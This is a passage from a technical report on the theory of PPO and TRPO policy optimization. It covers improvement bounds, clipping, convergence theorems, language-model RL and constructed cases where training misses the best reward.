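$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ \ge\ L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C \max_s D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma \max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

When the new policy equals the old one, the right-hand side is J(π_old). Any policy that raises the right-hand side above this value must have a higher return than the old policy. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every iteration, with exact advantages, therefore never lowers the return.

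At γ = 0.99, the penalty coefficient C is 39,600 times the largest absolute advantage, max|A|. The surrogate's possible gain is much smaller, because the discounted state visits sum to 100 and the expected advantage in each state is at most 2 max|A| times the total variation distance between the old and new policies. That distance is at most √(KL/2), so the penalty exceeds any possible gain once the largest KL divergence is above about 0.000013. The TRPO robot experiments allowed an average divergence of 0.01, nearly 800 times as much, and the first PPO update that Schulman and colleagues plotted in 2017 reached about 0.02.

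An update beyond this limit may still improve the policy, because the bound covers the worst case, in which every disagreement leads to the worst possible outcome. In most tasks, disagreements do less harm.

Language models are usually trained without a discount (γ = 1), which makes the constant C infinite. Stopping the sum in the proof after H tokens gives a finite bound on the error, 2H(H − 1)·max|A|·α². For a response of 1,000 tokens, this bound is about two million times max|A|·α².

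*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the TRPO bound with the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action. A model's answers don't affect which prompts it receives, so with exact advantages and the ratio for the whole response, the surrogate equals the return and needs no penalty. But the ratio for a long response is a product of many token ratios, and estimates based on it can be extremely noisy. Standard PPO and GRPO use a separate ratio for each token, so they don't correct for changes in the probability of the preceding text.

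### What TRPO relaxes and PPO drops

TRPO takes its form from this bound but gives up the guarantee in order to take useful steps. PPO moves further away from it:

| | Guaranteed update | TRPO | PPO with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on change | penalty of C times the KL divergence | hard limit on the KL divergence | clipped ratios, no KL term |
| Where it applies | the state with the largest change | average over visited states | each recorded action separately |
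| Advantages | exact | estimates | estimates |
| Optimisation | exact maximum | approximate step with a final check | several passes of gradient steps |

TRPO computes a step from simple approximations of the surrogate and the KL divergence, then uses a *line search* to shorten the step until the surrogate improves and the divergence is within the limit. Schulman and colleagues found that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy. Standard PPO has no equivalent check.

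"Trust Region Policy Optimization" compared the maximum with the average that replaces it only on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, because the maximum was too hard to compute on the other tasks. The version with the maximum learned somewhat more slowly but otherwise behaved similarly. This is weak evidence for using the average on harder tasks, although TRPO did tend to improve steadily on those too.

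*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later gave a theoretical basis for using the average divergence, by proving a bound with the divergence averaged over the old policy's states. From this it derives a limit on how much return a TRPO-style step can lose. With a KL limit of δ, the loss is at most √(2δ)·γξ/(1 − γ)², where ξ is now the new policy's largest absolute expected advantage in any state. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1,400ξ. But the performance difference lemma alone limits the loss to 100ξ, since the discounted state visits sum to 100. At this γ, the newer limit is stronger only when δ is below about 0.00005.

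### Clipping as a limit on total variation

PPO's clip is related to the total variation, although PPO has no KL term. Averaged over the old policy's states, the total variation equals half the average distance of the ratio from 1. For the robot's change from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1), the ratios are 1.5 and 0.25, so the total variation is ½ × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.3, as before.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, use this identity to write the averaged bound in terms of PPO's ratio, r(θ):

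$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[r(\theta)\,A\big] - \frac{\gamma\,\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\,|r(\theta)-1|\,\big]$$

If every ratio stays within ε of 1, the last average is at most ε, which limits the penalty. This reasonably explains why a rule about ratios should help at all, but it is far too weak as a guarantee. With γ = 0.99, the surrogate's gain in the first term is at most 100ξ, while the penalty is 1,980ξ if every ratio is 0.2 away from 1. The bound can guarantee an improvement only if the ratios' average distance from 1 is below about 0.01.

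PPO also leaves the penalty out of its objective. Wang and Yang (2026), in *ExO-PPO*, describe it as clipping the ratio and ignoring the penalty term. As a result, the clipped surrogate is not a lower bound on the improvement in return, as Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch (2025) state in *PPO in the Fisher–Rao geometry*. The improvement can be below the unclipped surrogate by as much as the missing penalty, and clipping does not always lower the objective by that much.

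Clipping does not bound the ratios, and *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) points out that the policy can end up arbitrarily far from the trust region. Even a ratio inside the clipping interval does not ensure a small KL divergence. With three or more actions, the recorded action can keep its probability while another action's probability falls towards zero, which makes the divergence grow without bound. Wang, He and Tan published a proof of this in 2020. Xie and colleagues cite the proof but regard the case as extreme, because it concerns a single sample and a real batch contains many.

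### A two-state example

The following example, constructed for this report, shows that maximising the clipped objective can lower the return even when every advantage is exact and every ratio stays inside the clipping interval.

An episode has at most two steps, and there is no discount. In state 1, action a leads to state 2 and action b ends the episode with a reward of 0. In state 2, a pays 0.1 and b pays 1.9. The policy cannot tell the states apart, so it plays a with the same probability x in both. It reaches state 2 with probability x and then earns 0.1x + 1.9(1 − x) on average, so

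$$J(x) = 1.9x - 1.8x^2$$

At x = 0.5, the return is 0.500 and the value of state 2 is 1.0. In state 1, action a has an advantage of +0.5 and b has −0.5. In state 2, a has −0.9 and b has +0.9. Action a is therefore better in state 1 and b is better in state 2, but the policy must use the same x in both states.

Suppose x rises to 0.6. The new policy's expected advantage is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.10 in state 1 and −0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.18 in state 2. The old policy reached state 2 in half of its episodes, so the surrogate changes by 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.18 = +0.010. The new policy reaches state 2 in six episodes out of ten, so the return actually changes by 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.18 = −0.008. The surrogate's estimate of the return is 0.510, but the actual return is 0.492.

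With ε = 0.2, clipping does not prevent this. At x = 0.6, the ratio is 1.2 for a and 0.8 for b. These are the endpoints of the clipping interval, so the clipped objective equals the unclipped one and also predicts 0.510. As x rises further, the terms from state 1 stay constant, while those from state 2 keep decreasing. The clipped objective is therefore largest at x = 0.6, where the return is lower than at the start.

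Collecting fresh data and maximising again gives this sequence:

| Maximisations so far | x | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.492 |
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.501 |
| 3 | 0.616 | 0.487 |

The best value is x = 0.528, with a return of 0.501. Each update starts in the right direction but overshoots this value, because the width of the clipping interval does not depend on how far away the best policy is.

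Small gradient steps would have raised the return. From x = 0.5, any increase of less than 0.056 raises it. The gradient there is 0.1, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 (taken directly on x) moves x to 0.51, and another on fresh data moves it to 0.516. The return rises with every step as x approaches 0.528. It falls in the example because the update keeps maximising on the old batch. Real PPO runs take a limited number of steps per batch and may stop well before the clipped objective's peak, so the example shows that the objective permits such a fall but doesn't show how often one happens.

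The example also fits the form of the TRPO bound. The surrogate is 0.5 + 0.1(x − 0.5), and the return is lower than the surrogate by exactly 1.8(x − 0.5)². The total variation distance between the two policies is |x − 0.5|, so the penalty missing from the surrogate is 1.8 times the square of that distance.

### When the policy can treat each state separately

If the action probabilities could differ between the two states, maximising the clipped objective would raise the probability of a to at least 0.6 in state 1 and lower it to at most 0.4 in state 2. The return would then be at least 0.6 × (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 1.9) = 0.708.

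More generally, an update that maximises the clipped objective in each state cannot lower the return if the advantages are exact, the old policy gives every action some probability, and the new policy can choose its action probabilities freely in each state. Leaving the policy unchanged makes the clipped objective zero in every state, so its maximum in each state is at least zero. The unclipped expected advantage is at least as large as the clipped one, so the new policy's expected advantage is also at least zero in every state. By the performance difference lemma, the return then cannot fall.

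*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) says that PPO's clipped objective defines no formal trust region, but that PPO still has a guarantee of monotonic improvement. It takes this guarantee from *Mirror Learning* (2022), a general theory of updates that maximise expected advantage minus a penalty for change. For PPO, the penalty is the gap between the unclipped and clipped objectives. Yet *Mirror Learning* also says that PPO "violates" the core principles of trust-region methods because it fails to limit the size of the update. PPO can have the guarantee without this limit because an exact update that improves every state does not need to be small. But a neural network shares its parameters between states, as the policy in the example does in an extreme form, so an update that helps in one state can do harm in another.

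### Simple Policy Optimization

Later methods replace the clip with a smooth penalty. *Simple Policy Optimization* (SPO) changes only the policy's objective and leaves the rest of PPO as it was:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[r(\theta)\,\hat{A} - \frac{|\hat{A}|}{2\varepsilon}\,\big(r(\theta)-1\big)^2\Big]$$

For a single sample, SPO's objective peaks at a ratio of 1 + ε if the advantage is positive and 1 − ε if it is negative, the same edges that PPO uses. Past the edge, where PPO's gradient is zero, SPO's gradient reverses and pulls the ratio back.

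In the two-state example, SPO with ε = 0.2 only moves x from 0.5 to 0.505, and the return rises slightly. The samples from the two states push x in opposite directions, so their gains nearly cancel while their penalties add.

Xie and colleagues prove that SPO's objective for one sample peaks at the edge of PPO's clipping interval, and that the best guaranteed improvement under a total-variation limit is at least as large as under a corresponding KL limit. Neither result shows that an SPO update raises the return. The averaged bound behind the method has a penalty that grows with 1/(1 − γ)², while SPO's penalty weight is |Â|/(2ε) and does not depend on γ. With exact averages and a large enough weight, a penalty of this kind can guarantee improvement, but SPO sets its weight to match the clipping interval.

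The experiments support the more modest claim that the penalty controls the ratio and makes larger networks easier to train. SPO and PPO were compared on six simulated robot tasks, with ten million steps each. With a three-layer policy network, each method had the higher return on three tasks. With seven layers and the same settings, PPO's returns fell on every task, and SPO did better on all six. SPO's largest batch average of the ratio's distance from 1 stayed below 0.2.

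*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün et al., 2026) puts the same penalty into GRPO. With only one gradient step per batch, the new objective and GRPO's give the same update, so they differ only when training reuses the responses. GRPO became unstable at around eight passes over each batch and collapsed by sixteen in most configurations, while the new version stayed stable for longer and reached similar accuracy.

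### Fisher–Rao PPO

Lascu and colleagues go further and prove that their update never lowers the return. They start from a new bound that replaces the squared total variation distance between the old and new policies in the worst state with two averages of that squared distance. The first is over the states that the old policy visits, and the second is over the states reached by following the old policy for a while, taking one action on which the policies differ, and then following the new policy. In this form, the bound is never weaker than TRPO's, because neither average can exceed the worst case.

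The old data do not show how often the policies would visit the states in the second average. To get a bound that depends only on the old policy's states, Lascu and colleagues assume a limit on the ratio of each state's frequency in the second average to its frequency under the old policy. The penalty grows with the largest ratio, so the bound can be very loose if the new policy often visits states that the old one rarely visited.

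Fisher–Rao PPO maximises the surrogate minus a smooth penalty that is at least as large as the total-variation term, up to a constant. The method is named after the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, which it applies to squared probability densities. With a finite set of actions, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared changes in the action probabilities, averaged over the states the old policy visits.

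The exact update cannot lower the return, however weak the penalty is. This holds because the theorem assumes that the policy's action probabilities can be set freely in each state, so the performance difference lemma applies as it does in the argument about clipping above. The proof does not need the assumption about how common states are, which only explains the choice of penalty.

Lascu and colleagues also prove results for policies with shared parameters, but only when the action probabilities are linear in those parameters. For the update to match the exact method, the features that define the policy must also be able to represent every advantage exactly. The two-state example fails this condition. Action a has an advantage of +0.5 in one state and −0.9 in the other, but features that are identical in the two states can only give it a single advantage. When the features can only approximate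 the advantages, the theorems include an extra error term.

All these results assume exact knowledge of how often the policy visits each state, and the theorems without an error term assume exact advantages too. Like PPO, the practical version of Fisher–Rao PPO uses sampled episodes, minibatches and neural networks, so the guarantee does not apply to it. In standard tests, it performed about as well as PPO, and Lascu and colleagues do not claim it does better.

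## What is proved about a whole training run

We need theorems about the whole run to know where training ends up, because PPO can converge even if some updates lower the return, and can settle on a poor policy even if every update raises it. Some of these theorems prove that PPO reaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the return is zero. Others prove that it reaches a global optimum, but they need stronger assumptions and cover versions of PPO that differ more from the ones in use.

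### Why the usual conclusion is a small gradient

Proofs that PPO reaches a stationary point adapt a standard argument about gradient ascent. The argument assumes that the return is *smooth*, meaning that moving the parameters by some distance changes the gradient by at most L times that distance. A gradient step with a learning rate η of at most 1/L then raises the return by at least η/2 times the squared length of the gradient. The return cannot keep rising forever, because rewards are bounded. If the starting policy falls short of the highest possible return by Δ₀, then over N steps

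$$\min_n |\nabla J(\theta_n)|^2 \ \le\ \frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta N}$$

With a shortfall of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, for example, the squared gradient must fall to 0.01 or less at some point in 2,000 steps. This proves that training reaches a point where the gradient is small, but not how high the return is there. The result holds even if the robot has learned to aim at the small basket.

PPO follows the policy gradient only on the first step of each batch, so a proof about PPO must also bound the error in the later steps.

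### Reused data as biased gradient ascent

Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, set aside the derivation from TRPO. They treat PPO as gradient ascent in which each batch supplies one accurate step and then several increasingly inaccurate ones. Their main tool is a limit on the inaccuracy. If g is the direction PPO follows, averaged over all possible data, then

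$$|\nabla J(\theta) - g(\theta, \theta_{\text{old}})| \ \le\ R\,|\theta - \theta_{\text{old}}|$$

for some constant R. The proof starts from the performance difference lemma. PPO's direction is wrong mainly because the new policy visits different states from the old one, and a small change in the parameters can change those visits only a little.

Suppose PPO takes K steps on each of C batches and no step direction is longer than G. After e steps on a batch, the parameters have moved by at most ηGe, so the error is at most RηGe. Putting these errors into the argument above gives

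$$\min |\nabla J|^2 \ \le\ \frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta C K} + \frac{1}{6}\,\eta^2 (K-1)(2K-1)\,R^2G^2$$

More steps per batch shrink the first term and increase the second. With K = 1 the second term vanishes, which leaves the result for ordinary gradient ascent. For larger K, the bound depends almost entirely on the product ηK, so halving the learning rate while doubling the number of steps per batch barely changes it.

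This gives a reason to reuse data. The safe limit 1/L is usually unknown, so designers choose a learning rate that may be far below it, and extra steps on old data compensate for the smaller steps without collecting more data. The case for reuse is weaker when the learning rate is already ideal. With the best choice of K, the bound falls in proportion to 1/C^(2/3), but the bound for ordinary gradient ascent falls in proportion to 1/C, so reuse can have the better bound only up to some number of batches. Döring and colleagues give the extreme example of the function −x², where one ideal gradient step reaches the maximum and any further biased steps can only make the result worse.

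The main theorem of Döring and colleagues covers sampled data in shuffled minibatches, as in real PPO. Sampling noise adds a term to the bound that shrinks as batches grow, and bias in the advantage estimates adds another. Longer training reduces neither term. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and limits on how large the gradient of the log-probability can be and how fast it can change. It also simplifies the clip by removing the gradient of every sample whose ratio is outside the interval, including samples that would correct a mistake in the policy. Döring and colleagues call their constants "huge" and present the result as an account of PPO's structure rather than a source of usable numbers.

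### Shrinking learning rates

*On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip* (Jin, Li and Wang, 2024) assumes less about the policy, requiring only that the action probabilities change smoothly with the parameters. The gradient of the log-probability can be unbounded, which can happen when a policy multiplies two parameters together, as the layers of a neural network do.

The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the parameters can move any distance, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that the noise dies away. A learning rate of 1/n at iteration n meets both conditions. If the rewards are also bounded and the advantage estimates are unbiased, the gradient tends to zero with probability one. If the estimates are biased, the squared gradient is only guaranteed to keep returning to a level proportional to the bias.

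The clip is the difficult part of the proof. A small parameter step changes an action's probability by a small amount, such as 0.01. If the old probability was 0.5, the ratio becomes 1.02, well inside the clipping interval. If it was 0.02, the ratio becomes 1.5, which is outside it. So only rare actions can leave the interval after small steps, and they make up little of the data. As the learning rate falls, the clip affects fewer samples and PPO's update approaches the ordinary policy gradient.

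The theorem thus shows that clipping and reuse do no lasting harm, but not that they help. Jin and colleagues present it as a result about the original algorithm, but their proof simplifies the clip in the same way as the Döring proof. A later paper on PPO's convergence calls the version they studied significantly simplified. Jin and colleagues also leave open whether the stationary points PPO reaches are good policies.

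### A critic that learns at the same time

Both theorems above take the advantage estimates as given. In a real run the critic is learning too. Its errors bias the policy's updates, and each change in the policy changes the values that the critic predicts. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse the policy and critic together in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*.

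The theorem bounds the average squared gradient and the critic's average squared parameter error over T updates. Suppose the learning rates shrink with T at suitable speeds, the batches grow, and the KL divergence permitted within each batch shrinks. Then both averages are at most of order T^(−2/5). Halving this bound takes about 5.7 times as many updates and about 11 times as many fresh episodes.

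A coupling number ρ measures the feedback between policy and critic, and the whole bound is multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ). This factor doubles every error term at ρ = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at ρ = 0.9. Up to constants, ρ is the square of the policy's learning rate divided by the critic's, so the bound is tighter when the critic learns faster than the policy. With λ = 1 in the advantage estimates, ρ is zero, because the critic is then only a baseline and its errors cancel on average.

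The clip adds an error whose upper bound is proportional to κ(1 + 1/ε)², where κ is the permitted KL divergence. With κ fixed, narrowing the clip from ε = 0.2 to 0.1 more than triples this bound. Su and colleagues note that a narrower clip is therefore not automatically more cautious, though the actual error may behave differently from the bound.

The assumptions are strong. The critic must be able to represent the true values exactly, and its training problem must have a well-behaved minimum. The program must recompute the advantages before every update, whereas standard PPO computes them once per batch. Every policy in the run must give every relevant action at least some minimum probability.

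That last condition is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. For the robot that walks with probability p and otherwise throws, the gradient of the return is 0.4p(1 − p), which approaches zero only if the probability of one of the two actions does. If both must keep a probability of at least 0.01, the gradient is always at least about 0.004. In a task like this, the condition can hold throughout a long run only if the designer builds a minimum probability into the policy. With a minimum of 0.01, the best available policy still throws 1% of the time, for a return of 0.896.

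### Advantage estimates near the end of an episode

While fitting their theory to finite episodes, Döring and colleagues noticed an oddity in how PPO estimates advantages. The method, generalised advantage estimation, is a weighted average of simpler estimates. The first uses one observed reward and then the critic's prediction, the second uses two observed rewards before the prediction, and so on. Their weights are (1 − λ), (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ², …, so estimates that use more observed rewards count for less.

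Near the end of an episode, only a few of these estimates are available, and the standard formula gives all the remaining weight to the longest. With λ = 0.95 and three steps left, the weights are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The combined estimate then relies almost entirely on observed rewards, and almost none of the averaging that should reduce noise remains. Döring and colleagues rescale the weights to keep their original proportions, which gives 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. This adds one factor to the code.

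They tested it on Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a spacecraft must land gently, using a standard PPO program with its default settings. On average over 20 runs, the rescaled version learned substantially faster and landed sooner. A version that rescaled as if every episode lasted the full 1,000 steps performed about the same as standard PPO, which suggests that the gain came from the steps just before landing. A small test on a simulated four-legged robot also went well.

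Whether this is a fault depends on why the data stop. If the episode has really ended, every longer estimate would equal the full observed return, so the standard formula still computes the original average correctly. The rescaled version reduces noise by relying more on the critic, so it could do worse where the critic predicts endings badly. Lunar Lander, where much depends on the last moments, is a favourable test for it.

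### Gradient domination

To get from a small gradient to a high return, a proof needs an inequality that connects them. *Gradient domination* is such an inequality:

$$|\nabla J(\theta)| \ \ge\ c\,\big(J^* - J(\theta)\big)$$

Here J* is the highest available return and c is a positive constant. If the condition holds, a policy with a gradient near zero must have a return near J*. Some theorems instead use the squared gradient for the same purpose.

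For the robot that chooses between walking and throwing, c is p, the probability of the best action. The gradient is 0.4p(1 − p) and the shortfall from the best return is 0.4(1 − p), so the gradient equals p times the shortfall. At p = 0.6, the gradient is a useful guide to the shortfall, since they are 0.096 and 0.16. At p = 0.001, the gradient is only 0.0004, although the shortfall is close to its maximum of 0.4. A test based only on a small gradient would count this robot as having converged.

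The robot can still learn to walk, but with exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, it needs about 2,500 gradient steps to raise its probability of walking from 0.001 to 0.5. With sampled data, it must also walk by chance before it can learn that walking is better.

Gradient domination can also fail completely. The robot that aims at the basket has a gradient of zero and a shortfall of 2, so no positive c works.

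A proof of global convergence therefore has to exclude bad stationary points, usually by assuming that the policy can set its action probabilities in each state freely or nearly so. It also has to ensure that the probabilities of good actions don't shrink towards zero, or use an update that still works when they are small. According to a University of Washington lecture on policy gradients, following the gradient guarantees only stationary points in general, but the right geometry and enough exploration can recover global optimality.

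### Mirror descent and very wide networks

*Mirror descent* is one way to change the geometry. It multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of η times its advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The same update exactly maximises a surrogate with a KL penalty when the policy can treat each state separately. For the robot, each update adds 0.4η to the logarithm of the odds of walking, however rare walking is. With η = 1 and exact advantages, the probability of walking rises from 0.001 to above 0.5 in 18 updates.

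In 2019 Boyi Liu, Qi Cai, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang used this idea to prove that a version of PPO with a KL penalty reaches a global optimum. Their policy and critic are extremely wide neural networks. Training can fit such a network to a target while barely changing any single weight, so the network behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters and is simple to fit. Jin and colleagues point out that this version of PPO no longer uses the ratio between the new and old policies.

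*Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2021) gave the first global result for a clipped version, and Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, developed it further. Both rest on rewriting the clipped objective as a *hinge loss*, a standard loss for classification:

$$|A|\,\max\big\{0,\ \varepsilon - \text{sign}(A)\,(r(\theta) - 1)\big\}$$

Maximising PPO's clipped objective has the same gradient as minimising a classification loss, in which each sample is classified by whether its action should become more likely. Huang and colleagues use this result to explain why PPO can work with an imperfect critic. An estimated advantage most often has the wrong sign when its true value is close to zero, and such samples have little weight in the loss.

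One theorem covers policies that store a separate probability for every action in every state. It assumes exact advantages and that training samples every action in every state infinitely often. No update lowers the value of any state, so the values converge. If some action still had a positive advantage at that point, the updates would keep raising its probability and the values could not have converged. So no action is better than the policy's average, which makes the policy optimal.

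For neural networks, the algorithm first uses mirror descent on the hinge loss to compute better action probabilities, then trains a wide two-layer network to reproduce them. The best policy found in T iterations, which need not be the last, falls short of the optimum by an amount of order 1/√T, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many iterations. The width of the clip changes the constant in this rate but not the power of T.

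Among other differences from ordinary PPO, this algorithm samples actions uniformly when it fits the new policy, which keeps rare actions in the data. The proof assumes that the critic can represent the action values of every policy, and that there is a limit on how much more often the optimal policy visits any state than the policies in training do. In a maze whose exit the starting policy almost never reaches, that limit is very large, and so is the bound. Huang and colleagues name the need for very wide networks as one of the main limitations of their work.

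### A penalty that keeps every action alive

*Non-Asymptotic Global Convergence of PPO-Clip* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies an update closer to PPO's own. Each update takes several ordinary gradient steps on the clipped objective, with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The penalty can be any *f-divergence*, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence in both directions, and the main results concern the two KL directions.

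The direction of the KL divergence affects whether a policy can drop an action entirely. Language-model training normally uses the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the current policy's actions. If the reference policy walks with probability 0.6 and throws with probability 0.4, a robot that always walks has a reverse divergence of log(1/0.6) = 0.51, so it can stop throwing entirely for a limited penalty. The *forward* KL divergence averages over the reference policy's actions, and it grows to infinity as the probability of any action the reference policy uses goes to zero.

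With the forward penalty, a policy whose penalised return is at least as high as the starting policy's must therefore give every action at least some positive minimum probability. Su and colleagues assume such a minimum, but here it follows from the objective. The minimum gives a positive constant for gradient domination, which Liu and colleagues use to prove that the shortfall from the best penalised return shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration. With the reverse penalty, they prove that PPO reaches a stationary point, and that it converges similarly fast once it is close to the optimum.

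The global optimum here is the best trade-off between return and penalty. For the robot with a forward penalty of weight 0.1, the best policy walks with probability 0.914 and earns 0.866, although always walking would earn 0.9.

The proof assumes exact gradients, a separate parameter for every action in every state, and training episodes that can start in any state. The constant for gradient domination contains the square of the smallest action probability, so the guarantee becomes very weak if training makes good actions rare (coverage collapse), or if a developer resets the reference policy to a model in which they are already rare. With γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, the proof guarantees an improvement only if the learning rates for all the steps on a batch add up to less than about 0.00000005.

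### Step size and success rate in language models

Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, study training in which a program marks each answer right or wrong. They argue that a small gradient is too weak a conclusion and work with the success rate J directly. For a single prompt, they split the gradient into

$$\nabla J = J(1-J)\,(g^+ - g^-)$$

where g⁺ is the average gradient of the log-probability over correct answers and g⁻ is the average over wrong ones. The best possible success rate is 1, so the shortfall is 1 − J. As long as g⁺ and g⁻ stay clearly apart, this is gradient domination with a constant proportional to the success rate, as in the robot example.

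Suk and Duan prove that the log-odds of success rise with each update if the step is small enough relative to the difference between g⁺ and g⁻. If the updates keep pointing towards correct answers strongly enough in total, the success rate approaches 100%. If that total stays limited and the steps shrink quickly, the success rate stalls below 100%. They also construct a case in which every update points in the right direction, but the steps are so large that the success rate falls each time until it reaches zero.

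The safe step gets smaller as answers get longer, which may explain why dividing by the response length makes GRPO more stable. The safe step also shrinks in proportion to 1 − J as the success rate J rises, whereas GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, takes a step proportional to √(J(1 − J)). A learning rate that is just safe when J is 50% would therefore be about three times too large at 90% and ten times too large at 99%. Suk and Duan suggest this may be why accuracy stops short of 100% in practice, but they have not tested it against other explanations. Their analysis covers a single step per batch without clipping.

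### The theorems side by side

| Result | Version of PPO | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Clipped, several steps per batch | Smooth action probabilities, shrinking learning rates | Gradient tends to zero, up to estimation bias |
| Döring and colleagues | Clipped, shuffled minibatches | Limited log-probability gradients, limited advantage bias | Small gradient at some point, up to noise and bias |
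| Su and colleagues | Clipped, with a learned critic | Minimum action probability, limited KL divergence, critic can represent true values | Average squared gradient and critic error of order T^(−2/5) |
| Boyi Liu and others, 2019 | KL penalty, mirror descent | Very wide networks | Global optimum |
| Huang and colleagues | Clipped, mirror descent, then fitting a network | Wide two-layer networks, limited mismatch in visited states | Best policy within order 1/√T of the optimum |
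| Liu and colleagues | Clipped, with a KL penalty | Exact gradients, separate parameters for each state and action, starts in every state | Forward KL: best penalised return. Reverse KL: stationary point |
| Suk and Duan | One step per batch, no clip | Updates keep pointing towards correct answers, small enough steps | Success rate approaches 100% |

### Large networks and short runs

Training a large language model for a few thousand updates violates most of the assumptions in the proofs of global optimality. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible responses of 1,000 tokens, so the model cannot have separate parameters for each state, and training cannot visit every state. Training uses a fixed set of prompts, perhaps tens of thousands, and the return in the theorems is an average over the situations that training can produce. Even a model that provably reached the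 optimum on those prompts could do anything on others. Turner makes a related objection to applying such theorems to real agents.

The condition on action probabilities fails less obviously, because the guarantees depend on how small the smallest probability is. Language models usually choose tokens with a softmax, which never gives a token a probability of exactly zero but can give it one very close to zero. If the smallest probability is one in a million, its square reduces the constant for gradient domination by a factor of 10¹². Probabilities are even smaller when the whole response is treated as one action. A response of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 10^(−46).

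The results about stationary points suit large networks better because they allow shared parameters. But they assume plain gradient steps, whereas most PPO programs use Adam, and several of the results need learning rates that depend on unknown constants. The theorem by Jin and colleagues applies as the number of iterations goes to infinity, so a run that stops after a few thousand can end with a large gradient. A developer who sees the reward level off also can't tell from these theorems whether the policy is near a good optimum, near a bad one, or on a long plateau like that of the robot that almost never walks.

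The theorems are useful as a guide to what goes wrong when a setting changes. Several of them limit the total movement on each batch, which is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, so a developer who doubles the passes over the data will probably need a lower learning rate. Extra passes also can't remove the noise in a small batch, because they reuse the same samples.

In the simplified bound of Döring and colleagues, and in the bounds of Liu and colleagues and Su and colleagues, a narrower clipping interval only weakens the guarantee. This is poor evidence against clipping, because the theorems already assume small steps or a limited KL divergence, which excludes the large policy changes that clipping is meant to discourage.

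The most practical warning concerns critic error, which biases the advantage estimates. The proofs by Jin and colleagues and by Döring and colleagues show the gradient shrinking only to a level set by this bias, however long training continues. A higher λ reduces the bias but adds noise, which larger batches can offset. GRPO has no critic and so avoids this source of bias, but Döring and colleagues leave extending their proof to GRPO for future work.

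## Constructed cases where training falls short of the highest reward

Most proofs of global optimality assume, in some form, that good actions stay likely enough for training to find them. In the small constructed tasks below, either this assumption fails or the update itself moves the policy in the wrong direction. In each task, the reward ranks the outcomes correctly and some available policy comes arbitrarily close to the best outcome, but training ends at a worse policy or takes impractically long.

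### A sentence the model never tries

In an example Alex Turner used in work with Michael Einhorn, a language model completes the phrase "We had a". The completion "wedding" earns a reward of 1, "party" earns 0.5, and "party at Chuck E. Cheese", a chain of children's restaurants, earns 2. Suppose the model starts out choosing "wedding" and "party" equally often but almost never adds "at Chuck E. Cheese" after "party".

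The starting state is then worth about 0.75, so "wedding" has an advantage of +0.25 and "party" has −0.25. Each update makes "party" less likely, and so also the only sentence that earns 2. If the model adds the restaurant with probability q after "party", then "party" is worth 0.5 + 1.5q on average, which exceeds the value of "wedding", 1, only if q is above one third. Below that, even an update along the exact gradient makes "party", the first word of the best response, less likely.

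The exact gradient would at least raise q, the sentence's probability, but updates computed from samples cannot favour the sentence in particular until it has been sampled. If q is one in a million, a run of 100,000 samples has a 90% chance of never producing the sentence. Lowering the probability of one sampled word raises the others, but mostly those that are already common. A network that shares parameters between sentences might still make the missing sentence more likely by accident.

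Turner partly blames the way PPO computes advantages, because the update penalises any action that does worse than the policy's current average. The difficulty also extends beyond PPO, since any method that learns only from its own samples needs some way to try actions that don't yet look good.

### Poor starting points

PPO may fail to learn to prefer the best action even if it sometimes tries it. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) analyses PPO on bandits, which are tasks with a single decision per episode. If the starting policy prefers a fairly good action to the best one, PPO can be expected to strengthen that preference. In one example, the best action's expected probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.001 in six updates.

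Clipping contributes to training getting stuck on a worse action. With ε = 0.2, an action with probability 0.6 can rise to 0.72 before its samples stop contributing to the update, but an action with probability 0.2 can rise only to 0.24. The more probable action also appears in more of the samples. In tests from random starting points, about 30% of runs got stuck on a worse action. The paper's remedy is a wider clipping interval for rare actions.

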